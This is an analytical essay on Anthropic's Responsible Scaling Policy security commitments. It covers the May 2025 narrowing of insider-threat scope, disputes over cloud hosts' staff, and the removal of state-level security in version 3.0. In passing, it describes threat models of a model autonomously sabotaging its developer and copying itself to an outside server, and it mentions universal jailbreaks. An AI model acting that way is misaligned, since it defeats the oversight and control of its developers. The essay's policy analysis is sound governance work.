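No developer appears to have published the cost of its security programme, the number of people who can reach its weights, the time researchers spend waiting for approval, or the training runs it has delayed for security reasons. There also seems to be no public estimate in dollars for moving a developer from SL3 to SL4. Publishing the bandwidth limit or the list of exceptions would help a thief, but it is harder to see how publishing the total budget or the average wait for an approval would.

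These figures now matter for judging Anthropic's promises. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, analysed the 2026 rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. According to that analysis, Anthropic has committed to match competitors' safeguards if they are more effective and it can adopt them at a similar cost. An outsider who knows neither company's costs can't tell whether the cost condition is met.

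## What did Anthropic's May 2025 amendment change, and was it minor?

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard by replacing version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 31 March, with version 2.2. It first applied the standard eight days later, on 22 May, and released Claude Opus 4 under version 2.2. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

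The amendment fits in a footnote, but it determines which employees Anthropic promised to stop from stealing model weights. It qualifies the words "internal employees" in the list of people the promise covers.

### The old footnote and the new one

| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic promised | "robust insider risk controls to mitigate most insider risk" | "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" |
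| Whom it left out | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| What the terms mean | No definitions | Definitions that depend on a person's access |
| Later improvements | Part of "our ASL-4 preparations" | Part of "ongoing preparations for higher security levels" |

In version 2.1, Anthropic's security commitments excluded only threats from people who were both working for a state and highly sophisticated. From version 2.2, they excluded threats from anyone who met either condition. The company also stopped tying future improvements to ASL-4, a tier it had not yet defined.

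Excluding everyone who works for a state probably changed little, because the main text already excluded targeted state attacks and the new footnote mostly removed the old footnote's conflict with that text. Excluding sophisticated insiders matters much more, because most of them have no connection to any government. They include an engineer with a grudge, or one who wants to sell the weights to a criminal gang.

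In version 2.2, Anthropic defined a basic insider as someone with no persistent or time-limited access to "systems that process model weights", and a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to these systems or "can request time-limited access".

Whether someone counts as a sophisticated insider depends on their access to these systems, regardless of skill. A talented hacker in the finance department is a basic insider if he has no route to them, while a new graduate who can request an hour's access to fix a broken training run is a sophisticated one, even if his whole plan is to copy a file onto a drive. This would be true even if his colleagues turned down every request, because the definition requires only that he can make one.

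Anthropic did not explain who can make a request, or which systems "process" weights. If any employee can make one, the company has no basic insiders under a literal reading, which is presumably not what it meant.

Under the definition, engineers also remain sophisticated insiders when Anthropic replaces their persistent access with temporary access that a colleague has to approve, even though this makes theft harder.

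After the amendment, Anthropic still promised to stop only those insiders who neither have access to the model weights nor can request it. To steal the weights, such an insider would have to break into a protected system or use a colleague's access. An outside hacker who has stolen an ordinary employee's password has to do roughly the same thing, so the remaining promise about insiders adds fairly little to the promise about outsiders.

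Anthropic left the rest of the policy unchanged. The main text of version 2.2 still lists "internal employees" among the people in scope, and the summary at the front still describes the standard as high protection against "non-state attackers". An employee who steals weights for money is a non-state attacker, so someone who read everything but the footnote would conclude that the standard covers such employees. The policy also doesn't settle some cases. If a criminal gang bribes an engineer who has access, the gang is in scope and the engineer isn't. Anthropic's rule for unintended ambiguities leaves such a case to the judgement of the CEO or the Responsible Scaling Officer.

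### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, one for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security.

CBRN-3 concerns models that help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic argued that the danger from these models comes from large numbers of people using them without safeguards. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a way of writing prompts that reliably gets past a model's protections, than through theft. Anyone can copy a jailbreak from a web page, while only a "relatively small number" of employees could steal the weights, so in Anthropic's view these employees hardly affect the risk.

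This comparison is sensible but leaves out how long the access lasts. Anthropic aimed to strengthen its filters within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak, but it can't do anything about a stolen copy of the model.

If 100 people want to misuse a model, a jailbreak that Anthropic takes two weeks to block gives them 200 person-weeks of access. If a thief instead puts the weights on a file-sharing site, the same people have 5,200 person-weeks in the first year, so a public leak would have to be 26 times less likely than a jailbreak to add only the same expected exposure. This estimate is crude because people who download the weights still need expensive hardware, new jailbreaks may replace old ones, and a thief may keep the weights to himself. Leaks by employees with access may well be more than 26 times rarer than jailbreaks. But Anthropic's argument holds only if they are *much* rarer,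 and in the changelog Anthropic claims only that jailbreaks are more likely.

Anthropic also took stolen weights more seriously in the report it published when it activated the standard. It wrote that they could give attackers "persistent and unfettered access", allowing the long harmful exchanges "central to our threat model". This doesn't contradict the changelog, since theft can be both unlikely and very harmful, but it makes theft by the people best placed to commit it harder to dismiss.

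The "relatively small number" of possible thieves is limited reassurance, because one theft is enough to release the weights. The number affects how likely a theft is but not how bad it would be, and Anthropic did not publish it.

The other threshold, AI R&D-4, concerns models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. The company argued that the danger at this level comes from AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage", meaning a model working against the company while running inside it, and generally doesn't depend on theft.

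If that is right, it is odd that version 2.2 still requires a standard against theft at this threshold. Anthropic could reply that some of the same measures also help against sabotage. Limits on outgoing data, for instance, would slow down a model that tried to copy itself to an outside server. But a model doing research on Anthropic's machines is much like an employee with access to them, because it has legitimate permissions and knows the systems. The controls on people with access therefore seem most relevant to the danger Anthropic named, and Anthropic had just excluded those people from the standard. Anthropic may have meant to deal with the problem in the separate written case that the policy requires at this threshold.

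An Anthropic employee, speaking for himself, later defended the narrower scope in an online exchange. He argued that it is hard to secure weights against people with authorised access, and that the extra benefit of doing so is limited because the company has its own reasons to keep this group small and well vetted. For models at this level, he worried mainly about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

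That last claim goes further than the amendment. Anthropic defines ASL-2 security, the tier below, in nearly the same words, as keeping out most opportunistic attackers. If he is right, Anthropic didn't need most of the ASL-3 Security Standard for these models, including its protections against organised crime and corporate spies. A reader who thinks the standard was worth having for CBRN-3 therefore can't consistently accept his defence of the footnote.

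### How many employees did the promise stop covering?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised the amendment on 23 May, the day after the release of Opus 4. He objected that nobody outside Anthropic knew what fraction of employees could get access to systems that process weights. He guessed that this group includes anyone who can work with the weights other than through a restricted and well-secured interface, which could be a large share of the technical staff.

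A later critic had thought the footnote covered 50 to 100 people. He estimated that the Anthropic employee's reading, which also counted cloud companies' staff as insiders, would cover 2,000 to 3,000.

The number matters, though the share of staff is a poor measure of the share of danger. Take a company of 1,000 people, all equally likely to try to steal the weights. Suppose that half of those with access would succeed if the controls on them are weak, compared with one in a hundred of those without access. Stronger approval rules and monitoring might stop nine in ten of the thefts by people with access. If all 1,000 tried once, the results would be:

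| | 5% can request access | 40% can request access |
|---|---|---|
| Employees outside the promise | 50 | 400 |
| Employees still covered | 950 | 600 |
| Share of successful thefts by people outside the promise, weak controls | 72% (25 of 34.5) | 97% (200 of 206) |
| The same share, strong controls | 21% (2.5 of 12) | 77% (20 of 26) |

The success rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact figures. In the company where 5% of employees can request access, Anthropic could truthfully say that its commitment still covers the other 95%. But with weak controls, the commitment would no longer cover most of the danger from insiders. With strong controls, it would have stopped covering about a fifth of that danger, and "minor" would be fair. If 40% can request access, the change is large whether controls are weak or strong.

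The amendment is minor only if few people have access to the weights and Anthropic controls them well, which it no longer promises to do. It may still do so, since its two-person approval system applies to everyone who needs the weights. Anthropic also lists coercion of employees as a way for attackers to get in, and when it announced the new protections, it said it would keep improving its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats". But without the promise, it would be harder to argue that Anthropic had broken its standard if it later relaxed the approval rules for engineers to speed up research.

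How well approval rules work also depends on how many people are involved. If the second person has to come from the same group, 50 people can form 1,225 pairs who might conspire, while 400 people can form 79,800, about 65 times as many.

### Can Anthropic stop criminals without stopping insiders?

Anthropic still promised to be highly protected against organised criminals. Greenblatt doubted that it could keep this promise if the excluded group is large, because criminals typically get in by hacking an employee and using that employee's access. Anthropic's own list of attack methods begins with compromising employees' laptops and phones, for instance by tricking someone into revealing a password.

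The size of the group matters too. If each person with access has a 2% chance of falling for a well-made phishing email, there is a 64% chance that at least one person in a group of 50 will, and a chance of over 99.9% in a group of 400.

However, a dishonest engineer can touch a physical security key and explain to a colleague why he needs the weights at an odd hour, which a hacker on his laptop can't easily do. A company could therefore stop most hackers without stopping most dishonest staff, and this is the best argument for treating the two separately.

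Greenblatt's objection is still partly right, because a patient hacker can wait until an engineer gets approval for real work and then use the same session. To stop the hacker, the company has to limit what an approved person can do with the weights and watch for unusual behaviour, and those measures also stop an engineer who tries to steal them. If Anthropic is highly protected against organised crime, it must already have much of the protection against sophisticated insiders that it declined to promise. It then gained little from excluding those insiders from its commitment, except that it didn't have to argue that its protection against them was good enough.

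### How long does the standard have to last?

A security standard has to be good enough for every model up to the threshold where the next standard applies. Greenblatt considered this the more serious problem. He had some sympathy for the weaker standard at CBRN-3, but much less for it at AI R&D-4.

At the next research threshold, AI R&D-5, Anthropic would have to protect model weights against states. It defined the threshold as a pace that compresses two years of average progress into one. It estimated that the effective computing power of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024, so the threshold corresponds to roughly a thousandfold increase in a single year.

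Models can be very valuable to a thief long before that. Greenblatt guessed that a system just past AI R&D-4 would speed up AI research and development by about 1.5 times, and that Anthropic might not require the next level of security until the speed-up was around five times. His numbers measure the speed of research, while Anthropic's threshold measures overall progress, which also depends on how many chips companies can buy. Research might therefore have to go several times faster before overall progress doubles, which would further widen the range that ASL-3 security has to cover.

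A hostile or less careful developer that got such a model from an insider would gain the same speed-up. The changelog's argument about sabotage doesn't address this. Anthropic could say that a developer with a stolen model adds little danger as long as the model is not very dangerous, but that becomes less convincing the closer the model comes to AI R&D-5.

The same problem affects biological weapons. The next threshold, CBRN-4, covers models that could help a team with the skills of new PhD biologists come close to a world-class, state-backed weapons team. Anthropic's argument about large numbers of users applies to a model that gives some help to many amateurs, but not to one that falls just short of CBRN-4, because a single competent group with a stolen copy might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

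Anthropic could have changed the footnote again as its models improved, and it did promise to keep strengthening protections against insiders. But it would have had to tighten the rule voluntarily when access to the weights was most useful to its researchers. Greenblatt suggested instead that AI R&D-4 should trigger ASL-4 security immediately. He was probably right that the thefts he worried about call for ASL-4 security, but his proposal would have required Anthropic to protect its weights against states much earlier, spending far more money and losing more research time.

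### What employees can tell about their own company's security

Greenblatt also pointed out that an employee can judge her company's security by asking how she would steal the weights herself. If the company has promised to stop employees from stealing them and she can think of an easy way to do it, the company is breaking its promise and she can complain. After the amendment, an engineer with access who finds an easy way can't call it a breach, because the standard permits that weakness.

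The objection matters because outsiders can check so little. The people who work with the weights know most about how to steal them, and Anthropic had excluded these people. Employees without access can still ask themselves whether they could steal the weights, but they know less about the systems.

Under version 2.2, staff could still anonymously report possible violations to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised to investigate these reports and protect the people who made them. It also promised separate channels for other concerns, including the overall level of risk, and an engineer could use one of these to report that she was able to walk out with the weights. But if a violation was substantiated, the company had to take corrective action and document it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to tell the board promptly if the violation posed a material risk. The policy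 did not require any of this for a concern about something it allowed.

In March 2026 Anthropic expanded its reporting channels with a new policy that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. This would help an engineer who isn't sure which kind of insider she is.

### Comparison with RAND's SL3

RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including those who work with the weights. Before May 2025, Anthropic's promise was close to this standard. It covered most insider risk and left out only a kind of insider whom RAND would treat as part of a state operation. After the amendment, the promise was near SL3 for outside attackers but clearly short of it for insiders.

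The 50 people in the example above would fit within RAND's caps on access at SL3, as long as no more than 20 of them could copy weights. The 400 would exceed the caps, which add up to 170 people.

None of this means that Anthropic's actual security was below SL3. Two-person approval, monitoring and limits on outgoing data all appear in RAND's advice for that level, and the company may have met more of the benchmark than it promised. RAND had left open which models need SL3, so Anthropic could argue that Opus 4 didn't. But a developer that tells the public it has ASL-3 security should not lead people to think it has promised SL3.

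### Was Anthropic out of compliance before the change?

Greenblatt's most serious charge was about timing. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security once the company could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed it. Greenblatt asked why Anthropic would weaken the standard a week before the release unless its security met the new version but not the old one. If so, the company might have been breaking its policy in the days before 14 May.

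He presented this as a suspicion and offered innocent explanations himself. Anthropic might have met the old standard with interim measures the policy allowed, found them too expensive to keep up, and deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the rule changed. Or a late security review might have found a weakness, which the company covered with a temporary fix. He thought relying on a last-minute review would be poor practice but not a violation.

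It is also possible that Anthropic decided only after 14 May that it couldn't rule out ASL-3. Greenblatt hoped not, since this would leave at most eight days before the release, and it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its tests until it had lowered the standard. Version 2.2 says that ASL-2 was appropriate for all of Anthropic's "current models", which could suggest a late decision. But the same sentence is in version 2.1, and Anthropic may not have updated it, or may have meant only the models it had released.

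The wording of the old footnote suggests another explanation. Anthropic's Safeguards Report had to explain what "most insider risk" meant, and the policy didn't define it. Anthropic may have had decent controls but found such a vague claim impossible to defend, and so replaced it with one it could defend. In that case the company was never clearly in breach, but it would still have resolved the vagueness by choosing a less demanding commitment.

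The obligation could have applied even though Anthropic described the new protections as precautionary. Anthropic said that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3, that it had decided to prepare the protections after its previous model, and that it might remove them later. The important date is when it concluded that it could not rule out the threshold.

A breach is possible, but the evidence is far from establishing one. The timing is suspicious, since companies rarely rewrite a security rule without reason a week before they first have to meet it. But several of the alternative explanations are ordinary events in a company rushing to meet a new standard. Greenblatt did not think a short period of weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal, and he said other companies had worse commitments. He was concerned instead that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for it.

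People discussing his critique disagreed about whether a last-minute change is bad in itself. One reader thought the episode confirmed that companies will rewrite a policy whenever it gets in the way of a release. Greenblatt agreed that the policy was mostly toothless where its criteria are subjective, but he did not expect deliberate violations of clear procedures. He also thought security targets set in advance could still create useful expectations.

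Another reader argued that a developer learns more about the risks as a model approaches a threshold, and may honestly conclude that the standard was too strict. On this view, voluntary policies are valuable mainly because they show how a company is thinking. Greenblatt replied that people outside the company can only press for better policies if they have time to read them before they matter. The reader largely accepted this and suggested a public comment period before changes take effect. Version 2.2 requires Anthropic to publish a change before it applies but sets no minimum notice, so a day's notice would be enough.

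The suggestion is good. Even two weeks' notice would have let critics ask about the number of employees before the release of Opus 4 instead of after it. If the amendment was as minor as Anthropic claimed, giving notice would have caused the company little difficulty.

Anthropic does not appear to have answered Greenblatt's question about compliance. Nor does it seem to have published how many people can request access, when it concluded that it could not rule out ASL-3 for Opus 4, or any temporary measures it used before 14 May. The policy promised an outside review, but only of procedures, so the reviewer could not say whether Anthropic had met the old promise about insiders in substance. The reviewer could compare the date of Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4 with the date of the amendment.

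## Do Anthropic's promises cover the cloud companies that hold its weights?

Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to other companies, so it has to load the model weights onto machines in buildings that those companies' technicians maintain and their executives control. In November 2025 this started a second argument about the footnote on insiders that Anthropic had rewritten in May. The dispute was over whether these technicians and executives also count as insiders, and whether Anthropic was keeping its promise.

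### Who hosts the weights

Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider, and customers can also buy access to Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed all three as outlets for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which required ASL-3 protection.

The list of hosts has grown quickly since. In April, according to TechInformed, Anthropic signed a multi-year agreement with CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, and one with Amazon worth more than $100 billion over ten years. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* also lists $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft, $50 billion with the data-centre company Fluidstack, and all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, reported a six-year contract with Volta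 in August. That makes at least seven companies, though some of the capacity was not yet running when Anthropic signed for it. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* shows the scale of these deals.

Some of these hosts also compete with Anthropic. Google sells its own Gemini models, and according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*, SpaceX's AI business intended Colossus 1 mainly for its own model, Grok. Elon Musk, who runs that business, had called Anthropic "evil" earlier in the year. Renting the whole site keeps other customers off the machines, which is one of RAND's conditions for SL3, but the owner still controls the building.

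### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, sent Anthropic a version of his argument a month or two before he published it. He posted it on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Model weights are at most as secure as the company that hosts them, and ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's ASL-3 weights.
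2. Under the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic must be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, including any that these three companies have.
3. If a senior executive backed the attempt, such a team could obtain the weights from its own company's data centres without much difficulty.
4. So Anthropic is probably not meeting its standard.

Habryka inferred the weights' locations from the regions where Amazon and Google sold Claude. This evidence is imperfect because a cloud company can sell a model in one region and run it in another, but the Risk Report later supported the general point.

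He didn't think hosting the weights this way was especially reckless. He had long thought Anthropic's security commitments were unrealistically aggressive, but he objected that the company had not done what it promised. He also suspected, with little confidence, that Microsoft's security was weaker than the others' and that less capable outside attackers might succeed there.

Habryka put the chance that at least one of the three cloud companies had a team capable of stealing a customer's model at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. The entrepreneur Max Hodak told him that the theft would almost certainly be a felony, and that Microsoft would lose far more if caught than it could gain. Habryka replied with a hypothetical in which 30% of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, the theft made that 10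 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught was 10%. The theft would then have an expected gain of 3% of the company's value, so it would pay off unless getting caught cost more than 30%. This calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which executives would presumably consider, though Habryka pointed to Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a case where executives took such a risk for a smaller gain.

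These odds affect how much a gap in security would matter, but they don't settle whether Anthropic kept its promise. Anthropic promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams, and it did not limit this to teams that were likely to try.

### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds. He said it had made no exceptions for the companies Habryka named, and agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He also said he couldn't discuss specific partners.

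Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with its executives' support. He wrote that if so, Anthropic was in compliance, though he was sceptical of an assurance without evidence. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concerns.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and wrote the Carnegie Endowment's essay on if-then commitments, gave the same answer in public. He said he considered the threat out of scope since the update, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. The two replies are compatible, because Anthropic can apply the same standard in every data centre even if that standard doesn't require protection against the people who run them. But a reader who saw only Clinton's first reply would probably have taken it to mean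 that the weights were safe from those people.

Habryka objected that "insider" could not plausibly include another company's executives. Everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic, or at most its contractors. He argued that if handing weights to a company turned its chief executive into an insider, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the heads of rival companies, ask them not to use the weights, and still comply with its policy.

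Karnofsky answered that people with authorised access form a natural category, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work. He thought a definition on the website of CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, supported him, but allowed that his reading might be the idiosyncratic one. Another commenter searched RAND's report and found that it nearly always discusses insiders as employees, although one phrase, "insider threats (e.g., company employees)", suggests a wider group.

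Karnofsky then narrowed his reading. He had been thinking of sophisticated insiders as people with authorised access to the *weights*, and even after asking around he didn't know why the footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights". A technician who maintains a server has access to a system that processes weights, but almost certainly isn't authorised to access the weights. On Karnofsky's narrower reading, this technician is not a sophisticated insider, and Anthropic has promised to stop him.

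Karnofsky accepted this. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought this revived his original charge, since most data-centre managers and executives probably have no authorised access either.

| Who can be a sophisticated insider | Is a provider's executive with no authority over the weights excluded? | What decides whether Anthropic kept its promise about him |
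|---|---|---|
| Only people who work for Anthropic (Habryka) | No | Whether he could get the weights |
| Anyone, at any company, with access to systems that process weights (the footnote's wording, applied to providers) | Yes, if he can reach the machines | Nothing: he is out of scope |
| Anyone, at any company, with authorised access to weights (Karnofsky's later account) | No | Whether he could get the weights |

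### What Anthropic requires of its hosts

The ASL-3 standard's criterion on third-party environments extends the other criteria to partners' data centres. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer must also review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.

This criterion supports Habryka, because it means Anthropic can't lower its standard by moving the weights to someone else's building. But it also gives Karnofsky some support. If the same standard applies at the partner's site, it is natural to apply the distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders there too, and the insiders there are the partner's staff. The footnote itself counts against this reading, because it qualifies the words "internal employees", and Amazon's technicians are not Anthropic's internal employees.

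*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* says briefly that Anthropic's partners must implement "equivalent security controls", including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, audit logs, approval for access to model deployments, and "insider threat protections". Anthropic also listed attacks on cloud providers among the ways a thief might reach the weights, so it had plainly considered that its hosts could be a weak point and that their staff could be a threat.

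The scope of "equivalent" is less clear. A host that matches Anthropic's own standard for insiders must stop staff who have no access to the relevant systems from stealing the weights. At Anthropic, those staff might work in finance or sales. At a cloud company, the standard could leave out the people who maintain the machines, and their employer may compete with Anthropic.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They had this access for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026, and Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or breached the company's core networks, and cloud providers were not involved. The incident is weak evidence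 about data centres, but it shows that Anthropic doesn't always notice quickly when a supplier's workers exceed their permissions.

### What confidential computing could change

Companies routinely encrypt data while storing or sending it, but chips normally have to decrypt it to work on it. Confidential computing is meant to protect it during that work too. The hardware keeps the data encrypted except inside a sealed-off area, and proves cryptographically which software is running there before the data's owner releases the key. If this works as intended, a cloud company can own, maintain and switch off a machine without being able to read the weights on it. Anthropic would then depend less on the honesty of the cloud company's staff and more on the design of the chip.

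It would also undermine Habryka's first premise, because weights can be safer than the company that hosts them if that company can't decrypt them.

Anthropic has published a paper on running models this way. Habryka read it as an account of what data centres would need before they could protect weights from someone with physical control of the machines. He wrote that most of the measures in it were not standard practice, and inferred from this and the paper's timing that Anthropic's own hosts did not fully comply with the recommendations. That is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic could recommend to the whole industry measures that its own contracts already require. Clinton could have settled the matter, but didn't feel free to talk about partners.

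One commenter defended the cloud companies, noting that Amazon designs its cloud so that no employee, however senior, has a mechanism for reading customers' data, and that the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps. Another pointed out that the same providers host classified work for the US government. Habryka replied that protecting against an individual operator does not protect against a company with unlimited access to its own hardware, and that as far as he knew Claude ran in ordinary data centres. According to the Anthropic Risk Report, Anthropic does put one version of Claude in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, but that version is for national security customers with clearances.

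The same report lists ten notable controls on weights. Several restrict what an outsider can do with stolen credentials, for instance by rejecting requests from unapproved network locations. Confidential computing is not on the list, but the list is selective and Anthropic redacted part of the material, so the company could be using it.

Meanwhile, adding hosts has made the protection more valuable. Habryka's 6% for three companies is about the combined chance if each had an independent 2% chance of deciding on an attempt. With seven such companies, the figure would be 13%. That is probably too high for the current hosts, because a small cloud company with no model of its own has less reason to try, but each new host still adds people Anthropic has to trust.

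### Which premise carries the dispute

The public argument was mostly about the second premise, whether the promise covers the hosts' staff. I think the third matters more. On both Habryka's reading and Karnofsky's later one, Anthropic kept its promise only if the hosts' staff could not get the weights, and neither man could show whether they could. Habryka relied on general knowledge of data centres, and Karnofsky on his impression of controls he couldn't describe.

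Only the reading in the middle row of the table makes the third premise irrelevant, but it oddly implies that the more of a host's staff can reach the machines, the fewer people Anthropic has promised to stop. This reading also doesn't fit well with a promise to stop corporate espionage, since AI rivals that host the weights have a motive to steal them and an unusually good opportunity.

Another exclusion in the standard might have served Anthropic better. It leaves out about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, because a stolen model would help them little. That reason arguably applies to Google, which already has comparable models, but the exclusion's wording doesn't fit. Habryka noted that a host would not need the novel attacks that define this group, and that counting every company of similar ability would bring the total well above ten.

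So Anthropic and its critic could both defend their positions from the same text. Habryka could cite the ordinary meaning of "internal employees" and the explicit promise about corporate espionage. Karnofsky could cite a broader use of "insider" common in security work and a footnote that defines insiders by access instead of employer. Habryka was only 75% confident that a neutral judge would side with him, and no such judge existed, because Anthropic itself settles ambiguities in the policy. An outsider can therefore be right about what most readers understood the promise to mean and still be unable to show that Anthropic broke it.

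Habryka suggested that Anthropic openly exempt the major compute providers, which he thought would be a fine decision. Failing that, he suggested using a word other than "insider" for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least defining the term. None of these changes would have required new security measures. Karnofsky said he would push for clarification in the next version of the policy.

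Three months later, in the Risk Report it published with the rewritten policy, Anthropic still described its programme as protecting ASL-3 weights against corporate espionage. It still defined sophisticated insiders as insiders with access to "systems that process model weights", without saying whose employees it meant. But it gave a franker reason for not protecting against them. In May 2025 it had argued that theft by these insiders added little to the risk. Now it wrote that stopping them, like stopping the most capable states, would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

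## Why did Anthropic withdraw its commitment to security against state attackers?

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to protect its model weights against states once its models became dangerous enough. The ASL-3 Security Standard did not cover states that target the company, but Anthropic planned a stricter tier, ASL-4, to protect against them. Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from 24 February 2026, has no such tier. Anthropic now recommends security against states to the whole industry, but promises anything like it for its own models only under certain conditions concerning its competitors.

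### A tier without contents

Under the old policy, two thresholds triggered ASL-4: CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state, and AI R&D-5, for models that could double the pace of AI progress. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls that the old policy gave little detail about ASL-4. People generally took it to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed programmes once its models reached these thresholds. GovAI equates ASL-4 with RAND's SL4 but adds that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 tier.

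Anthropic says it deliberately left ASL-4 and the tiers above it largely undefined because it was hard to choose safeguards for models several generations away. That was sensible in 2023, and in the first version of the policy Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

Anthropic reached ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The same day, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reported that the company had not kept its 2023 promise. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the tiers worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would alert the company before a model reached the next level, and that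 Anthropic had not provided these.

In its changelog, Anthropic dates the decision to March 2025, seven weeks before it released Opus 4. It explained that it would no longer promise to define the next level's evaluations in advance, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a fair point, since a model can be close to a biological threshold but far from a research one. Instead, Anthropic promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

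It is about half right to say that Anthropic made the change quietly. The changelog records it, and after a reader pointed this out, Obsolete amended its article to say that a marked-up copy of the policy discussed the change. But on its page of policy updates, Anthropic mentions only the new promise to reconsider thresholds, not the one it replaced.

The missing standard mattered more for security than the missing tests. When Anthropic released Opus 4, it announced that it had ruled out the model needing ASL-4. It could do this because it had written down the thresholds that determined the need. If the model had needed ASL-4, nobody outside the company could have said what Anthropic had to build.

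### Company plans and industry recommendations

In version 3.0, Anthropic lists four thresholds. For each one it gives its own plans in one column and, in another, "ambitious industry-wide recommendations" that it says it cannot commit to following alone. These are the parts that bear on theft:

| What the model could do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
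| Help expert teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Sabotage its developer's work in ways that make a later catastrophe likelier | Nothing specific to theft | Nothing specific to theft |
| Double the pace of AI progress | Ambitious research projects on security; central logs of all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4, and protection against malicious insiders with full access |

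Anthropic changed its plans for future security but, as GovAI stresses, did not lower any protection it already had. At the two thresholds where readers had expected security against states, the column covering Anthropic itself now lists ASL-3 protections and research.

Anthropic writes that it expects to keep meeting its recommendation for known kinds of weapons. It doesn't write this about the more destructive weapons, and at the threshold for automated research it says it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. In a second post on the rewrite, also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that where Anthropic doesn't say it expects to meet a recommendation, it presumably doesn't expect to. He is inferring this from what Anthropic leaves out, but the pattern in the table supports his conclusion.

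Anthropic recommends that, at the research threshold, developers argue that theft won't help even teams backed by top-tier states, and says this would likely take about SL4. But SL4 is meant to stop the top cyber powers' *standard* operations. A model that doubles the pace of AI progress would surely be a top priority for them, and stopping their top-priority operations takes SL5. Anthropic reconciles the two by saying that developers need not defend against anyone bound by a credible safety regime, so SL4 is enough only if the strongest states have joined one.

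Anthropic also recommends protection against employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, a group it had excluded from its own standard in May 2025.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. It defines two of them using the term "highly capable", which for now refers to models at the research threshold.

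| Anthropic's name for the situation | When it applies | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, along the lines of its recommendations | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
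| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it matches them |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

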